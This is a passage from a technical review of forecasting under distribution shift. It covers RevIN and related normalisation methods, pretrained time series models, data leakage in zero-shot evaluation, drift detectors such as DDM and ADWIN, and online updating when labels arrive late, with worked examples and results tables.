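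Discrepancy can also be too pessimistic. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, consider a regression in which only the noise variance changes. Suppose it is 1 in the first half of the data and 3 in the second half and at the next step. The discrepancy is 1 with equal weights and 0 with all the weight on the second half. Choosing weights by discrepancy alone would therefore discard the first half, although the best predictor has not changed and the first half is less noisy. For a line through the origin with evenly spread inputs, this would triple the variance of the estimated slope compared with equal weights.

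Brock and Nagler instead study what they call oracle drift. They take the model in the class that is best for the weighted past and measure how much worse it does now than the model that is best now. In the noise example, the oracle drift is 0. Small changes in the rule also affect oracle drift less than they affect the discrepancy. Suppose the input is always 1 or −1, the true slope moves from 1 to 1.1, and the class contains all slopes between −2 and 2. The oracle drift is then 0.1² = 0.01, while the discrepancy, with differences counted in both directions, is 0.61.

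When the noise variance rises, every model's error rises too, so past errors underestimate the next one, and the discrepancy correctly reflects this. Oracle drift is a better guide than the discrepancy to whether old data still helps to choose a model, but computing it requires the best current model, which is what the forecaster is trying to find.

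## Forecasting models that normalise away changes in level and scale

Differencing removes a wandering level from a whole series before model fitting. Neural forecasters more often remove it from each example separately. Each example pairs a window of past values, often several hundred, with the values over the period that follows, called the horizon. If a town's electricity use has doubled since the training period, many new windows lie outside the range of the training windows. Rescaling all the data by the training mean and standard deviation doesn't help, because it shifts and scales old and new windows identically.

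Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift*, rescale each window by its own statistics instead. Their method, RevIN, has four steps:

1. Compute the window's mean μ and standard deviation σ.
2. Subtract μ from every value in the window and divide by σ.
3. Let the network make a forecast from the rescaled window.
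4. Multiply the forecast by σ and add μ.

The original version also multiplies the rescaled window by a learned number and adds another, then reverses both operations after the forecast.

The window 100, 102, 104, 106 has a mean of 103 and a standard deviation of 2.24, so the network receives the normalised values −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the next value is 108, the correct normalised output is 2.24. A window ten times larger, 1,000, 1,020, 1,040, 1,060, gives the network the same input, and an output of 2.24 then converts back to a forecast of 1,080. Normalisation restores the overlap between training and test inputs, so a network trained only on values near 100 can forecast a series near 1,000.

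### What has to carry over from the window

RevIN relies on a version of the covariate shift assumption, namely that after rescaling, the future depends on the past in the same way at every level and scale. The input window's mean and standard deviation must therefore be a good guide to the forecast period.

Suppose a new sensor adds 50 to every reading just after the window ends, so the next value is 158. The network still forecasts 108. To forecast 158, it would have had to output 24.6 in rescaled units. No forecaster could predict this jump from the window alone, but RevIN also distorts later windows that span the jump. The window 102, 104, 106, 158 has a standard deviation of 23.4, which shrinks the usual step of 2 from 0.89 units to 0.09. The distortion ends only when all four values come from after the jump. With a window of 336 hourly values, that takes two weeks.

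The premise also fails when the level itself is informative. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a signal that stops rising at a maximum. For instance, suppose a power line carries at most 106 megawatts. After 100, 102, 104, 106 the load stays at 106, but after 50, 52, 54, 56 it rises to 58. The two windows are identical once rescaled, but the correct rescaled forecasts are 1.34 and 2.24. If both windows are equally common, a network that minimises squared error predicts 1.79 for each, which gives forecasts of 107 instead of 106 and 57 instead of 58. With the level as an input, one rule would fit both windows. Removing the level can turn a covariate shift into a concept shift, just as leaving out smoking did at the rehabilitation centre.

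Kim and colleagues expected the gap between the statistics of an input window and those of its forecast horizon to stay roughly constant. Berthelier and colleagues measured this gap on real series, in units of the window's standard deviation, and found that it varied even for a single user. RevIN's learned scaling could not correct even a constant gap, because the step after the forecast exactly reverses the step before it.

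### Methods that relax the premise

Dish-TS allows the window and the horizon to have different levels and scales. One small network computes a level φ and a scale ξ for the window, and another computes φ′ and ξ′ for the horizon. The forecast is

ŷ = ξ′ f( (x − φ)/ξ ) + φ′.

For the window 100, 102, 104, 106, the second network could learn to return 111, the mean of the next four values if the trend continues. Because it sees only the window, it can learn regular changes but can't predict a jump that the window gives no sign of. Berthelier and colleagues note that the network also needs careful regularisation.

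SAN cuts the window into slices and normalises each with its own mean and standard deviation, rather than those of the whole window. It then predicts the statistics of future slices from those of past ones. With slices of two values, the example window has slice means of 101 and 105, from which a model could predict means of 109 and 113 for the next two slices.

Two windows can have the same mean and standard deviation but repeat at different intervals, such as every 24 hours and every 12. FAN, a frequency-based method, extracts the main frequencies from the window and forecasts the remainder separately. *TIFO* (Piao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead weights frequencies by their stability, scoring each one by its mean amplitude across the training windows divided by the standard deviation of that amplitude. For example, a cycle whose amplitude averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1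 scores 10. Small networks turn these scores into weights, and the forecaster receives the series rebuilt from the weighted frequencies. On ETTm2, a set of readings from an electricity transformer, TIFO lowered the mean squared error of two standard networks, PatchTST and iTransformer, by 33.3% and 55.3% respectively. The scores come from the training period, so they can be wrong if a stable cycle later changes.

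A strong cycle can also hide smaller movements. If a daily cycle has a standard deviation of 100 and the remaining fluctuations have a standard deviation of 5, RevIN divides both by about 100, which reduces the fluctuations' standard deviation to about 0.05. *PULSE* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) estimates the repeating part from calendar information, normalises only the remainder, and predicts how the repeating part will evolve. With this method, a simple network matched or came close to the best results on 12 benchmarks.

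Subtracting and dividing never change the shape of a distribution, so a skewed window stays skewed. *NoRIN* (2026) instead uses a non-linear function that can change the shape.

Other methods keep or restore some of the information that RevIN removes. Non-stationary Transformers (2022) rescale the window but pass its mean and standard deviation to the attention layers, which set how much each time step draws on the others. Windows that differ only in level or scale can then lead to different forecasts. This method works only for networks with attention. *Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models* (2026) removes only part of the level and scale, with the amount set by a number α from 0 (no normalisation) to 1 (standard RevIN).

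*Dynamic TMoE* changes the network rather than the window, adding a specialised sub-network during training whenever recent data differ sharply from older data. It reports a mean squared error 10.4% lower on average across nine benchmarks.

### Do the gains hold up?

Kim and colleagues reported that RevIN significantly improved forecasts on various real data sets, and it became a standard part of forecasting networks. Later results have been more mixed. Berthelier and colleagues trained PatchTST with different kinds of scaling and tested it on later dates and on customers or sensors not in the training data. The table shows the mean squared errors for forecasts from 504 past values. These errors are comparable only within a data set.

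| Data and steps ahead | One scaling for all data | RevIN | RevIN, trained on errors in rescaled units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 24 | 22.32 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Electricity, 504 | 23.04 | 1.22 | 0.87 |
| Solar, 24 | 2.20 | 1.28 | 1.23 |
| Solar, 504 | 3.59 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| Traffic, 24 | 6.02 | 6.77 | 6.72 |
| Traffic, 504 | 6.99 | 8.28 | 8.25 |

RevIN reduced the error on Electricity by about 95%, but differences between customers probably explain much of this gain. For customers already in the training data, it reduced the 24-step error on later dates by 58%. On Traffic, where level and scale differed little between training and test data, RevIN raised the error by 12% and 18%, although the 18% figure comes from a single training run.

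The last column shows the effect of measuring the training loss before step 4. A squared error in rescaled units is the ordinary squared error divided by σ², so windows with large swings no longer dominate training. This is a form of example weighting, but the weights are unrelated to a density ratio. Leaving out RevIN's learned scaling made almost no difference. Li, Shao and colleagues (2025) also found no benefit from the learned scaling on four forecasters in *APT*.

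Fu and Yang (2025), in *Noise or Signal?*, tested RevIN on DLinear, a simpler model than PatchTST that forecasts each future value as a weighted sum of past values plus a constant. They also tried a version of RevIN that uses the median and the median absolute deviation, which outliers affect less than the mean and standard deviation. The table shows mean squared errors for forecasts from 336 past values.

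| Data and steps ahead | DLinear alone | With RevIN | With median scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 (transformer), 96 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.128 |
| ETTh2 (transformer), 720 | 0.340 | 0.222 | 0.228 |
| Exchange rates, 96 | 0.061 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Exchange rates, 720 | 0.346 | 0.842 | 0.797 |
| Electricity, 96 | 13.3 | 104.0 | 12.9 |
| Electricity, 720 | 25.0 | 36.8 | 24.9 |

A little algebra shows what RevIN does to such a model. If the linear forecast is Σwᵢxᵢ + b, RevIN changes it to

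Σwᵢxᵢ + (1 − Σwᵢ)μ + σb.

When RevIN is applied to DLinear, the division by σ cancels everywhere except in the constant term. RevIN mainly constrains the model so that adding 1 to every value in the window adds exactly 1 to the forecast. This constraint reduced the 720-step error by 35% on ETTh2 but more than doubled it on exchange rates. One possible reason is that exchange rates can stay above or below their long-run level for longer than the window. DLinear alone can learn to pull forecasts towards that level, whereas with RevIN it can use only the levels in the window. Fu and Yang compared only versions of DLinear, so we cannot tell from their results whether any of them beats the "no change" forecast.

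The Electricity results contradict those of Berthelier and colleagues. Fu and Yang blame extreme outliers, but a difference in data cleaning may also matter. Berthelier and colleagues removed customers with many missing values and windows in which nothing changes. In Fu and Yang's version, the standard deviation was on average about 500 million times the median absolute deviation, which suggests that many windows were constant for more than half their length. Fu and Yang also tried a rule that chose between RevIN and a robust version according to how often a data set had breaks, but it did worse than using median scaling everywhere.

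Li and colleagues compared RevIN with its successors on both complex and simple forecasters. The table shows mean squared errors for iTransformer, which uses attention across series, and for SparseTSF, a much simpler model.

| Data | Forecaster | None | RevIN | Dish-TS | SAN | FAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | iTransformer | 0.863 | 0.421 | 0.587 | 0.418 | 0.512 |
| ETTh2 | SparseTSF | 0.515 | 0.399 | 0.933 | 0.619 | 0.467 |
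| Exchange rates | iTransformer | 0.783 | 0.468 | 0.496 | 0.499 | 0.502 |
| Exchange rates | SparseTSF | 0.352 | 0.478 | 0.531 | 0.350 | 0.443 |

Every kind of normalisation improved iTransformer, but only RevIN and FAN improved SparseTSF on ETTh2. On exchange rates, SparseTSF without normalisation beat every version of iTransformer. A large gain for a complex network may therefore mean only that the network did badly without normalisation. RevIN's successors are harder to train but rarely beat it in this comparison, which Li and colleagues ran to test an add-on of their own.

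### Forecasters trained in advance

Pretrained forecasters, also called time series foundation models, extend the idea of one model for every level and scale much further. Developers train them on huge collections of series, then apply them to new data without changing their parameters, which is called zero-shot forecasting. Like the foundation models for tables, they adapt only through the data they receive as input, so after a jump, their forecasts change as new values enter the history.

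*Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main models work. Most split the history into short patches and treat each one roughly as a language model treats a word. TimesFM predicts the next stretch from the earlier patches, adds its prediction to the history, and repeats. Moirai-2.0 also predicts in rounds, but it feeds back several possible values instead of one, so uncertainty carries over to later steps. Toto, trained largely on monitoring data from computer systems, uses attention both within each series and between related series. Chronos-2 and TiRex treat the future as missing patches and fill them all in at once, so early mistakes don't feed into later steps. TiRex is a recurrent network, which keeps a running memory of the series instead of using attention.

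All of these models except Toto learn to predict quantiles. For a predicted 90% quantile q, the loss is 0.9(y − q) if the outcome y is above q and 0.1(q − y) if it is below. An outcome 10 units above the prediction gives a loss of 9, and one 10 units below gives a loss of 1. The expected loss is lowest when 90% of outcomes fall below the prediction. The 10% and 90% quantiles form an interval that should contain 80% of outcomes.

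### Accuracy and coverage on new data

*Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) tested six such models on three series. Two were recent and outside any known training data: vehicle counts at a Romanian road junction, recorded every second for two hours, and hourly electricity figures for Poland's national grid from 2024 and 2025. The third was the daily price since 1993 of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The table shows percentage errors, calculated by dividing each absolute error by the average size of the forecast and the outcome.

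| Data and distance ahead | Pretrained forecaster | Simple method |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic, 10 seconds | 17% (Chronos-2, TimesFM) | 22% (ARIMA) |
| Traffic, 30 minutes | 28% (Chronos-2) | over 35% (running average) |
| Power, 12 hours | 3.9% (Chronos-2, TiRex) | 13% (running average) |
| Power, 4 weeks | 6.4% (Chronos-2) | 19% (ARIMA) |
| SPY, 1 day | 0.80% (TiRex) | 0.79% (random walk with drift) |
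| SPY, 252 days | 8.3% (TiRex) | 9.7% (ARIMA) |

The large advantage on power data is partly due to weak baselines. Electricity use follows strong daily and weekly cycles, but none of the simple baselines repeated the values from the same hours a week earlier. On one-day share prices, where there is little to predict, pretraining gave no advantage.

Accurate forecasts did not always come with reliable intervals. An 80% interval should miss 20% of outcomes. On traffic, TimesFM was almost perfectly calibrated 10 seconds ahead, but at 30 minutes its intervals missed about 93% of outcomes, and those of Moirai-2.0 missed about 76%. The coverage of Chronos-2 and TiRex stayed within 6 percentage points of the 80% target at every horizon, and Toto's was 7 points off at 30 minutes. The 30-minute figures are uncertain because the two-hour recording allows only two tests of that length under the study's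 procedure. But the intervals of TimesFM and Moirai-2.0 also got worse at longer horizons on SPY.

Michael and colleagues attribute these differences to the models' architectures, but their study includes only one or two models of each type, and the models also differ in training data. Michael and colleagues also describe Chronos-2 as converting values into a fixed vocabulary, which is how the original Chronos works, according to Laglil and colleagues.

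### Non-stationarity inside the networks

A pretrained forecaster can adapt to a change only if its internal representation of the history reflects that change. In *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models*, Choi, Shook and Dubrawski (2026) tested whether this holds for the pretrained models Chronos-2, MOMENT and TOTEM. They simulated 128-step windows that were stationary, had a trend, or changed in mean or variance halfway through. They then used a linear classifier to identify the type of window from each model's internal features.

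When the changes were large, simple summary statistics identified them almost perfectly. As the changes became smaller, Chronos-2's features remained the most informative, followed by MOMENT's. With TOTEM's features, the classifier soon began to confuse changes in mean with stationary windows. These results show that the features contain information about the changes, but not that the models use it well in their forecasts. All of the changes also happened within a window, so they remained visible after rescaling. The experiment therefore does not test whether the networks keep the overall level that RevIN removes.

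Choi and colleagues also varied the coefficient on the previous value from 0.6 (stationary), through 1 (a unit root), to 1.1 (explosive). The internal features changed gradually, with no jump at 1. This is not very surprising, because unit-root tests also cannot reliably distinguish a coefficient just below 1 from a random walk in a series this short.

### Does fine-tuning help?

Users with enough data can fine-tune a pretrained forecaster by continuing its training on their own series. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead keeps each weight matrix W fixed and trains only two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

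Laglil and colleagues tested both methods on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 95 combinations of data set, frequency and horizon. The table shows the average quantile loss of Chronos-2 relative to a forecast that repeats the last season, so lower values are better.

| Size of data set | Zero-shot | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.423 | 0.577 | 0.477 |
| Medium | 0.364 | 0.387 | 0.357 |
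| Large | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.301 |

Fine-tuning did not consistently improve accuracy in these results, although the abstract says that it does. Full fine-tuning made Chronos-2 worse on small, medium and large data sets, by 36% on the small ones. LoRA improved it by 2% on medium data sets and 3% on large ones. Full fine-tuning did lower the medium-range loss on transport data by 5.5%. For TTM, a smaller pretrained model, it lowered the average loss by 1.4% on large data sets and by less than 1% on small ones, and made no difference on medium ones.

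Two features of the study may have made fine-tuning less effective. Laglil and colleagues used the same training settings for every data set, and these may have been poorly suited to small ones. Both models had also been pretrained on part of GIFT-Eval's training data, so fine-tuning had less to add than it might on an unfamiliar series.

Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested fine-tuning on two years of daily electricity use in one home. They fine-tuned a version of TimesFM with about 500 million parameters and trained SAMFormer, a network with fewer than 50,000, from scratch. Forecasting 128 days ahead, SAMFormer had a mean absolute error of 4.28 and the fine-tuned TimesFM 4.49. Without fine-tuning, TimesFM had scored 4.63 and TiRex, another pretrained model, 3.78 at the same horizon. If the two sets of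 scores are comparable, TiRex without fine-tuning was the most accurate. But two years of data contain very few separate 128-day periods, and results from one home are weak evidence about others.

### When the test data are not new

A forecast is called zero-shot if nobody updated the model's parameters on the test series. Zero-shot scores are meant to measure how well a model forecasts unseen series, but Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting*, point out that the model may already have trained on similar series, or may retrieve them while forecasting. They want developers to report the training data, any retrieved series and the computing budget with each score.

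Overlap between training and test data is hard to avoid. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth et al., 2025) traced 401 data sets used by 22 published models. Only 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. For example, the training data for Lag-Llama and Timer included a set of Australian electricity data that served as a zero-shot test for Chronos and TimesFM. Different names can hide such overlaps, since the Electricity data set is also called ECL and ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014. In documented cases, leaks of this kind improved test scores by more than 50%.

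A model can also gain an unfair advantage without seeing the test series. If it trains on German share prices through the crash of early 2020, it learns when and how sharply markets fell, which helps it "forecast" American prices for the same months. Rolling-origin evaluation on the American series does not prevent this, because the information comes from the German one.

Meyer and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid, in which a model trained only on bus, train and road data forecast metro ridership. Its mean absolute error was 43% lower when the training data continued through the test period than when they ended before it (248 versus 439).

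In the Madrid experiment, nearly all the training series were closely related to the test series, so Meyer and colleagues also tested a case where few were. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, including seven share indices but not the S&P 500. In one version the index data ended in December 2019, and in the other it continued through 2020. Up to 1 May 2020, the average error on the S&P 500 was about 217 in the first version and 190 in the second, and the second had the lower error in eight of ten runs. After that date, the errors were almost equal, at 108.7 and 108.3. This suggests that the improvement came from including the crash in the training data, and not simply from adding a year of data. Nobody has measured how large the effect is in the big pretrained models.

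Meyer and colleagues therefore propose two requirements for a clean test. The test series must be new, and every test value must be later than the latest training data of any model compared. The SPY prices in the study by Michael and colleagues fail the second requirement and probably the first. The Polish electricity data are new, but they meet the second requirement only if none of the six models trained on any series from the same months.

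## Updating a model as new labels arrive

A pretrained forecasting model with fixed parameters can respond to a change only through the history it receives as input. When true values keep arriving, the model can also be refitted. Refitting requires choosing how much past data to use, because recent data describe the present better but there are fewer of them.

### How much of the past to keep

Suppose the mean of a series rises by d at every step, and each observation adds independent noise with standard deviation s. The forecaster estimates the next mean by averaging the last n values. The noise in this average has variance s²/n. The values are on average (n + 1)/2 steps older than the one to be predicted, so the average lags behind the next mean by d(n + 1)/2. The expected squared error is therefore

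s²/n + d²(n + 1)²/4.

With s = 1 and d = 0.01, the best window is about 27 steps.

| Values averaged | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.201 |
| 27 | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.057 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.255 | 0.265 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 25.05 | 25.05 |

Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives n²(n + 1) = 2s²/d². When n is large, this means that

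n ≈ 1.26 × (s/d)^(2/3).

If the drift is half as fast, the best window is 59% longer and the error is 37% lower.

The exponent depends on the kind of drift. If the mean follows a random walk whose steps have standard deviation q, its movements partly cancel, and the best window is about 1.73 × s/q. With q = 0.01, the best window is 173 steps and the error is only 0.012.

The same trade-off applies to whole models. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) considers classifiers with VC dimension ν and a distribution that changes by at most Δ per step. Training on the last r examples gives a statistical error of order √(ν/r) and a drift error of at most order rΔ. The two balance when r is of order (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), so the best window is again proportional to Δ^(−2/3). For ν = 11 and Δ = 0.0001, ignoring constants, r is about 1,000 and each error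 is about 0.10. The total error is of order (νΔ)^(1/3), which matches the lower bound for drifting distributions given earlier.

### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

These formulas require d or Δ, which a forecaster rarely knows. Mazzetto and Upfal avoid estimating the drift and test whether a longer window is still safe:

1. Start with the most recent example, so r = 1.
2. Compute every model's average loss on the last r examples and on the last 2r, and find the largest difference between the two averages.
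3. If this difference is no more than four times the statistical error expected for r examples, double r and repeat. Otherwise stop and use the last r examples.

The resulting error is provably, with high probability, within a constant factor of the best guarantee for any window, apart from a logarithmic term that grows very slowly. The method requires computing the largest difference over all models, which is hard for some model classes.

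The constant factor can matter in practice. In the drifting-mean example, the averages over the last r and 2r values differ by about 0.005r. If the threshold is 4/√r, the test usually passes at r = 64 and fails at r = 128, so the method averages 128 values. Its squared error is then about 0.42, which is far below the 25 from averaging 1,000 values but seven times the minimum. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) estimates the statistical error from the data, which gives tighter bounds for some discrete distributions and allows infinitely many possible values.

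Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, fit one model to each candidate window and use the longest window whose model does not do much worse on recent data than the models from shorter windows. Specifically, for every shorter window of i periods, the longer window's model may exceed the shorter one's average loss over those i periods by at most a threshold τ(i), which falls as i grows.

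For a simple average under squared error, the excess loss equals the squared difference between the two averages. Suppose the mean jumped from 0 to 1 fifty steps ago, the noise has variance 1, and τ(i) = 9/i. A 200-step window has an average of about 0.25, so its excess loss over the last 50 steps is about 0.56. This exceeds the threshold τ(50) = 0.18, so the method rejects the window. It still accepts windows of up to about 87 steps, because a little old data does not make the average clearly worse.

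Huang and Wang tested the method on nurse staffing, using emergency department visits in New York City. Relying on data more than six months old cost twice as much as using only the previous week's. Their method cost 3% to 64% less than the alternatives they tried.

### Detectors that watch the error rate

A drift detector keeps the current model until its errors suggest that something has changed. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and coauthors proposed in 2004, tracks the model's error rate p over the i examples since the last reset and its standard deviation,

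s = √( p(1 − p)/i ).

It remembers the values p_min and s_min from when p + s was lowest. The implementation in scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.DDM*, part of a Python library for data streams, gives a warning when

p + s ≥ p_min + 2s_min

and signals a change when the 2 becomes a 3. The learner can store the examples that arrive after the warning and train a new model on them if the alarm follows.

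ADWIN, from Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, keeps a window of recent errors and checks every way of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the two parts contain n₀ and n₁ examples, and their error rates differ by more than

√( (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ½ log(4n/δ) ), with n = n₀ + n₁,

it drops old examples. The window therefore grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change. When the error rate has not changed, the chance of a false alarm at any one step is at most δ.

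The table shows roughly how many examples each detector needs after a change, ignoring random variation and setting δ = 0.002.

| Change in error rate | Examples before the change | DDM | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 1,000 | 100 | 225 |
| 10% to 30% | 10,000 | 310 | 215 |
| 10% to 12% | 10,000 | 4,800 | never |

DDM becomes slower to detect a change as its history grows, because it averages new errors with all the old ones. ADWIN compares new errors with older ones, so a long history does not slow it down. But its threshold is conservative and, with 10,000 earlier examples, never falls below about 2.9 percentage points, so ADWIN misses a rise of two points. Practical versions use a tighter threshold that accounts for the variance.

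DDM has no comparable limit on false alarms. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10%, and DDM starts checking after 30 examples. The model has a 14% chance of making exactly one mistake in those 30. If that sets the minimum, the alarm threshold is 0.132. Six mistakes in the first 60 examples, the expected number, then give p + s = 0.139 and trigger an alarm even though nothing has changed.

An alarm also does not show what kind of shift has occurred. In the example of the young and the old, reversing the mix of ages raises the error rate from 14% to 26% without any change in the labelling rule. Both detectors would respond to this increase as they would to concept drift. They also miss any change in the rule that leaves the error rate the same.

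### Retraining on a schedule

The simplest alternative is to retrain at fixed intervals. If a learner retrains every 1,000 examples, it uses an outdated model for an average of 500 examples after a sudden break. In the table, both detectors respond to the jump to 30% in fewer than 500 examples, but not to the rise to 12%. Scheduled retraining has no false alarms, but it uses computation even when nothing has changed.

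Retraining also has to discard enough old data. A model refitted on 10,500 examples, of which only the last 500 came after a break, still learns mostly from the old distribution.

Under steady drift, a longer interval between retrainings makes the model lag further behind the data. If the forecaster in the first example recomputes the average of the last 27 values only every 27 steps, its mean squared error roughly doubles, from 0.057 to about 0.116. An error-rate detector may take a long time to raise an alarm here, because no single step looks like an abrupt change. A learner can retrain both at regular intervals and after an alarm.

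### Dynamic regret

Dynamic regret measures how well a learner keeps up with a moving target. Let F_t(θ) be the expected loss of parameters θ at step t, and let θ_t be the parameters the learner uses. The dynamic regret over N steps is the sum of

F_t(θ_t) − min over θ of F_t(θ)

for t = 1, …, N. It compares the learner at each step with the best parameters for that step.

An older measure, static regret, compares the learner with the best single θ for the whole period, which is too easy a standard under drift. If the mean rises steadily from 0 to 100 over 10,000 steps, the best constant forecast is 50. Its average squared distance from the mean is about 833, compared with 0.057 for the average of the last 27 values.

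No learner can have low dynamic regret on every sequence. Suppose the mean at each step is 1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever happened before. Any forecast has an expected squared distance of at least 1 from the mean, so the expected regret over N steps is at least N. Useful bounds therefore depend on how much the mean moves, which can be measured by the path variation V, the sum of the absolute changes in the mean between consecutive steps.

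In the steady-drift example V = Nd, and the best window has a dynamic regret of about

1.19 × s^(4/3) × N^(1/3) × V^(2/3).

With N = 10,000 and d = 0.01, V is 100 and the regret is roughly 570. The regret per step goes to zero if V grows more slowly than N, but not if the mean keeps drifting at the same speed.

Path variation is a crude summary because it ignores when the movement happens. A calm year with one turbulent month can have the same V as a year of slow drift, but it needs long windows in the calm months and short ones in the turbulent month. Huang and Wang use a finer measure that divides the history into nearly stationary pieces. They prove that, for two broad classes of losses, their method achieves the best possible dynamic regret up to logarithmic factors, even though it isn't given the amount of movement in advance.

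### Density ratios that change over time

Sometimes new inputs keep arriving without labels. Yu-Jie Zhang and coauthors studied this problem in 2023 and called it continuous covariate shift. The learner has one labelled training set and receives a few unlabelled inputs at each step from a distribution that keeps changing. If the labelling rule stays the same, the learner can reweight the original training examples, but it needs a new density ratio at each step.

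Estimators that compare two fixed samples have too little data to track a population that changes as new labels arrive. Suppose 10 people arrive each day, and the share of old people is near 50% and rises by one percentage point a day. The learner estimates tomorrow's share from the last n days.

| Days used | Typical error in the share of old people (points) | Typical error in their weight |
|---|---|---|
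| 1 | 16 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 16 | 0.79 |

The last column is based on a training population in which 20% of people are old, so the correct weight is about 2.5. A one-day window includes too few people, and a 30-day window includes too many who arrived when the share of old people was lower.

Zhang and coauthors treat estimating the density ratio as an online learning problem. At each step, the loss measures how badly the current ratio separates training inputs from new ones, much as a classifier's loss would. The method runs several estimators with different memory lengths in parallel and gives more influence to those with lower recent losses, so it doesn't require knowing the speed of the shift. Zhang and coauthors prove a dynamic regret bound that grows with the total change in the input distribution, and use it to bound the predictor's excess risk. Like other importance-weighting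 methods, theirs still requires overlap and an unchanged labelling rule.

### Labels that the forecaster could not yet have

In time series forecasting, nobody has to label the data by hand, but the labels arrive late. Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *Online Time Series Prediction Using Feature Adjustment* that a forecast of the next 24 values can be fully scored only 24 steps later. When the model updates, it therefore learns from the errors of a forecast it made 24 steps earlier.

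Much of the research on online forecasting ignored this delay. Lau, Shao and Yeung (2025), in *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting without Information Leakage*, describe the problem with an input of five values and a forecast of four:

1. At step 10, the model receives values 3 to 7 and "forecasts" values 8 to 11, although values 8 to 10 are already known.
2. At step 11, the last value arrives, and the model trains on values 8 to 11.
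3. At step 12, the evaluation scores its next forecast, which covers values 9 to 12. The model has already trained on three of these four.

With a horizon of 48, 47 of the 48 values overlap. Low error in such a test may show only that the model has fitted those values. In a fair test, the model at step 10 receives values 6 to 10 and forecasts values 11 to 14, and nobody can score the complete forecast before step 14.

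*Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026) points out that a label can leak information from after its date. If a label dated Monday records total sales from Monday to Sunday, a model that uses it on Tuesday has information about five future days.

### Updating a forecaster with delayed labels

*Act Now* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that removing the leak can make online updating perform worse than leaving the model unchanged. Lau and colleagues' results show the same for some forecasters. They trained each model on the first 20% of a series and tested it on the last 75%. The table gives mean squared errors for 48-step forecasts.

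| Data and forecaster | No updates | Ordinary updates with delayed labels | Fast and slow updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2, DLinear | 3.39 | 6.25 | 3.08 |
| ETTh2, PatchTST | 6.57 | 5.72 | 4.47 |
| Traffic, DLinear | 0.77 | 1.46 | 0.68 |
| Traffic, PatchTST | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Ordinary updates almost doubled DLinear's error on both data sets, although they improved PatchTST's forecasts. For one-step traffic forecasts, the updates raised DLinear's error to about 10¹⁵.

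The last column shows Lau and colleagues' own method. Its slow updates train on a random selection of recent examples whose outcomes are complete. Its fast updates train a small correcting network before outcomes are complete. They use the newest true value together with the model's own forecasts for the remaining steps, and give distant steps less weight. The method usually beat a model without updates, but on electricity data it raised iTransformer's 48-step error from 4.94 to 6.02.

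The long test periods in earlier studies may favour updating. Huang and colleagues note that these studies left 70% of the data for testing, a period so long that users would probably have retrained the model anyway. They instead used 60% for training and 30% for testing. Their method leaves most of the forecaster fixed and adds a correction to its internal features. A small network computes the correction from the current features and the gradients of recent errors, so it can respond to the current situation even though those errors come from earlier predictions. Averaged over three forecasters and three horizons, the method lowered the error on all 13 data sets, by 1% to 12.6%.

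Updating the parameters was not always the source of the gain. In one variant, Huang and colleagues trained the correcting network and the forecaster for three more passes over the training data. On PEMS04, a road traffic dataset, iTransformer's error fell from 0.140 to 0.119 with later updates and to 0.120 with all parameters frozen. The frozen version still received the gradients of recent errors as an input.

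Updating a second model can take less compute than changing a pretrained forecaster. *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) fits a linear forecaster to the incoming data and takes a weighted average of its forecasts and those of the pretrained model. The weights depend exponentially on past losses. For instance, if each weight is proportional to exp(−loss), forecasters with losses of 2 and 3 get weights of 73% and 27%. One component of the weighting reacts quickly to recent losses and another changes slowly.

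### Test-time adaptation for forecasting

Forecasting methods can use the true values as they arrive, while test-time adaptation for images usually has to rely on indirect signals such as entropy. The forecasting methods typically freeze the forecaster and train small calibration modules that adjust its inputs and outputs.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting*, examined when these methods use the true values. TAFAS, a method from 2025, forecasts in batches. Once the first part of a batch's outcomes is known, it updates its modules on those values and revises the rest of the forecasts. A forecaster could instead add the new values to its input and make a fresh forecast. Wang and colleagues found that, for the same future steps, fresh forecasts made at the end of the batch were generally more accurate than the original forecasts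 after TAFAS had revised them.

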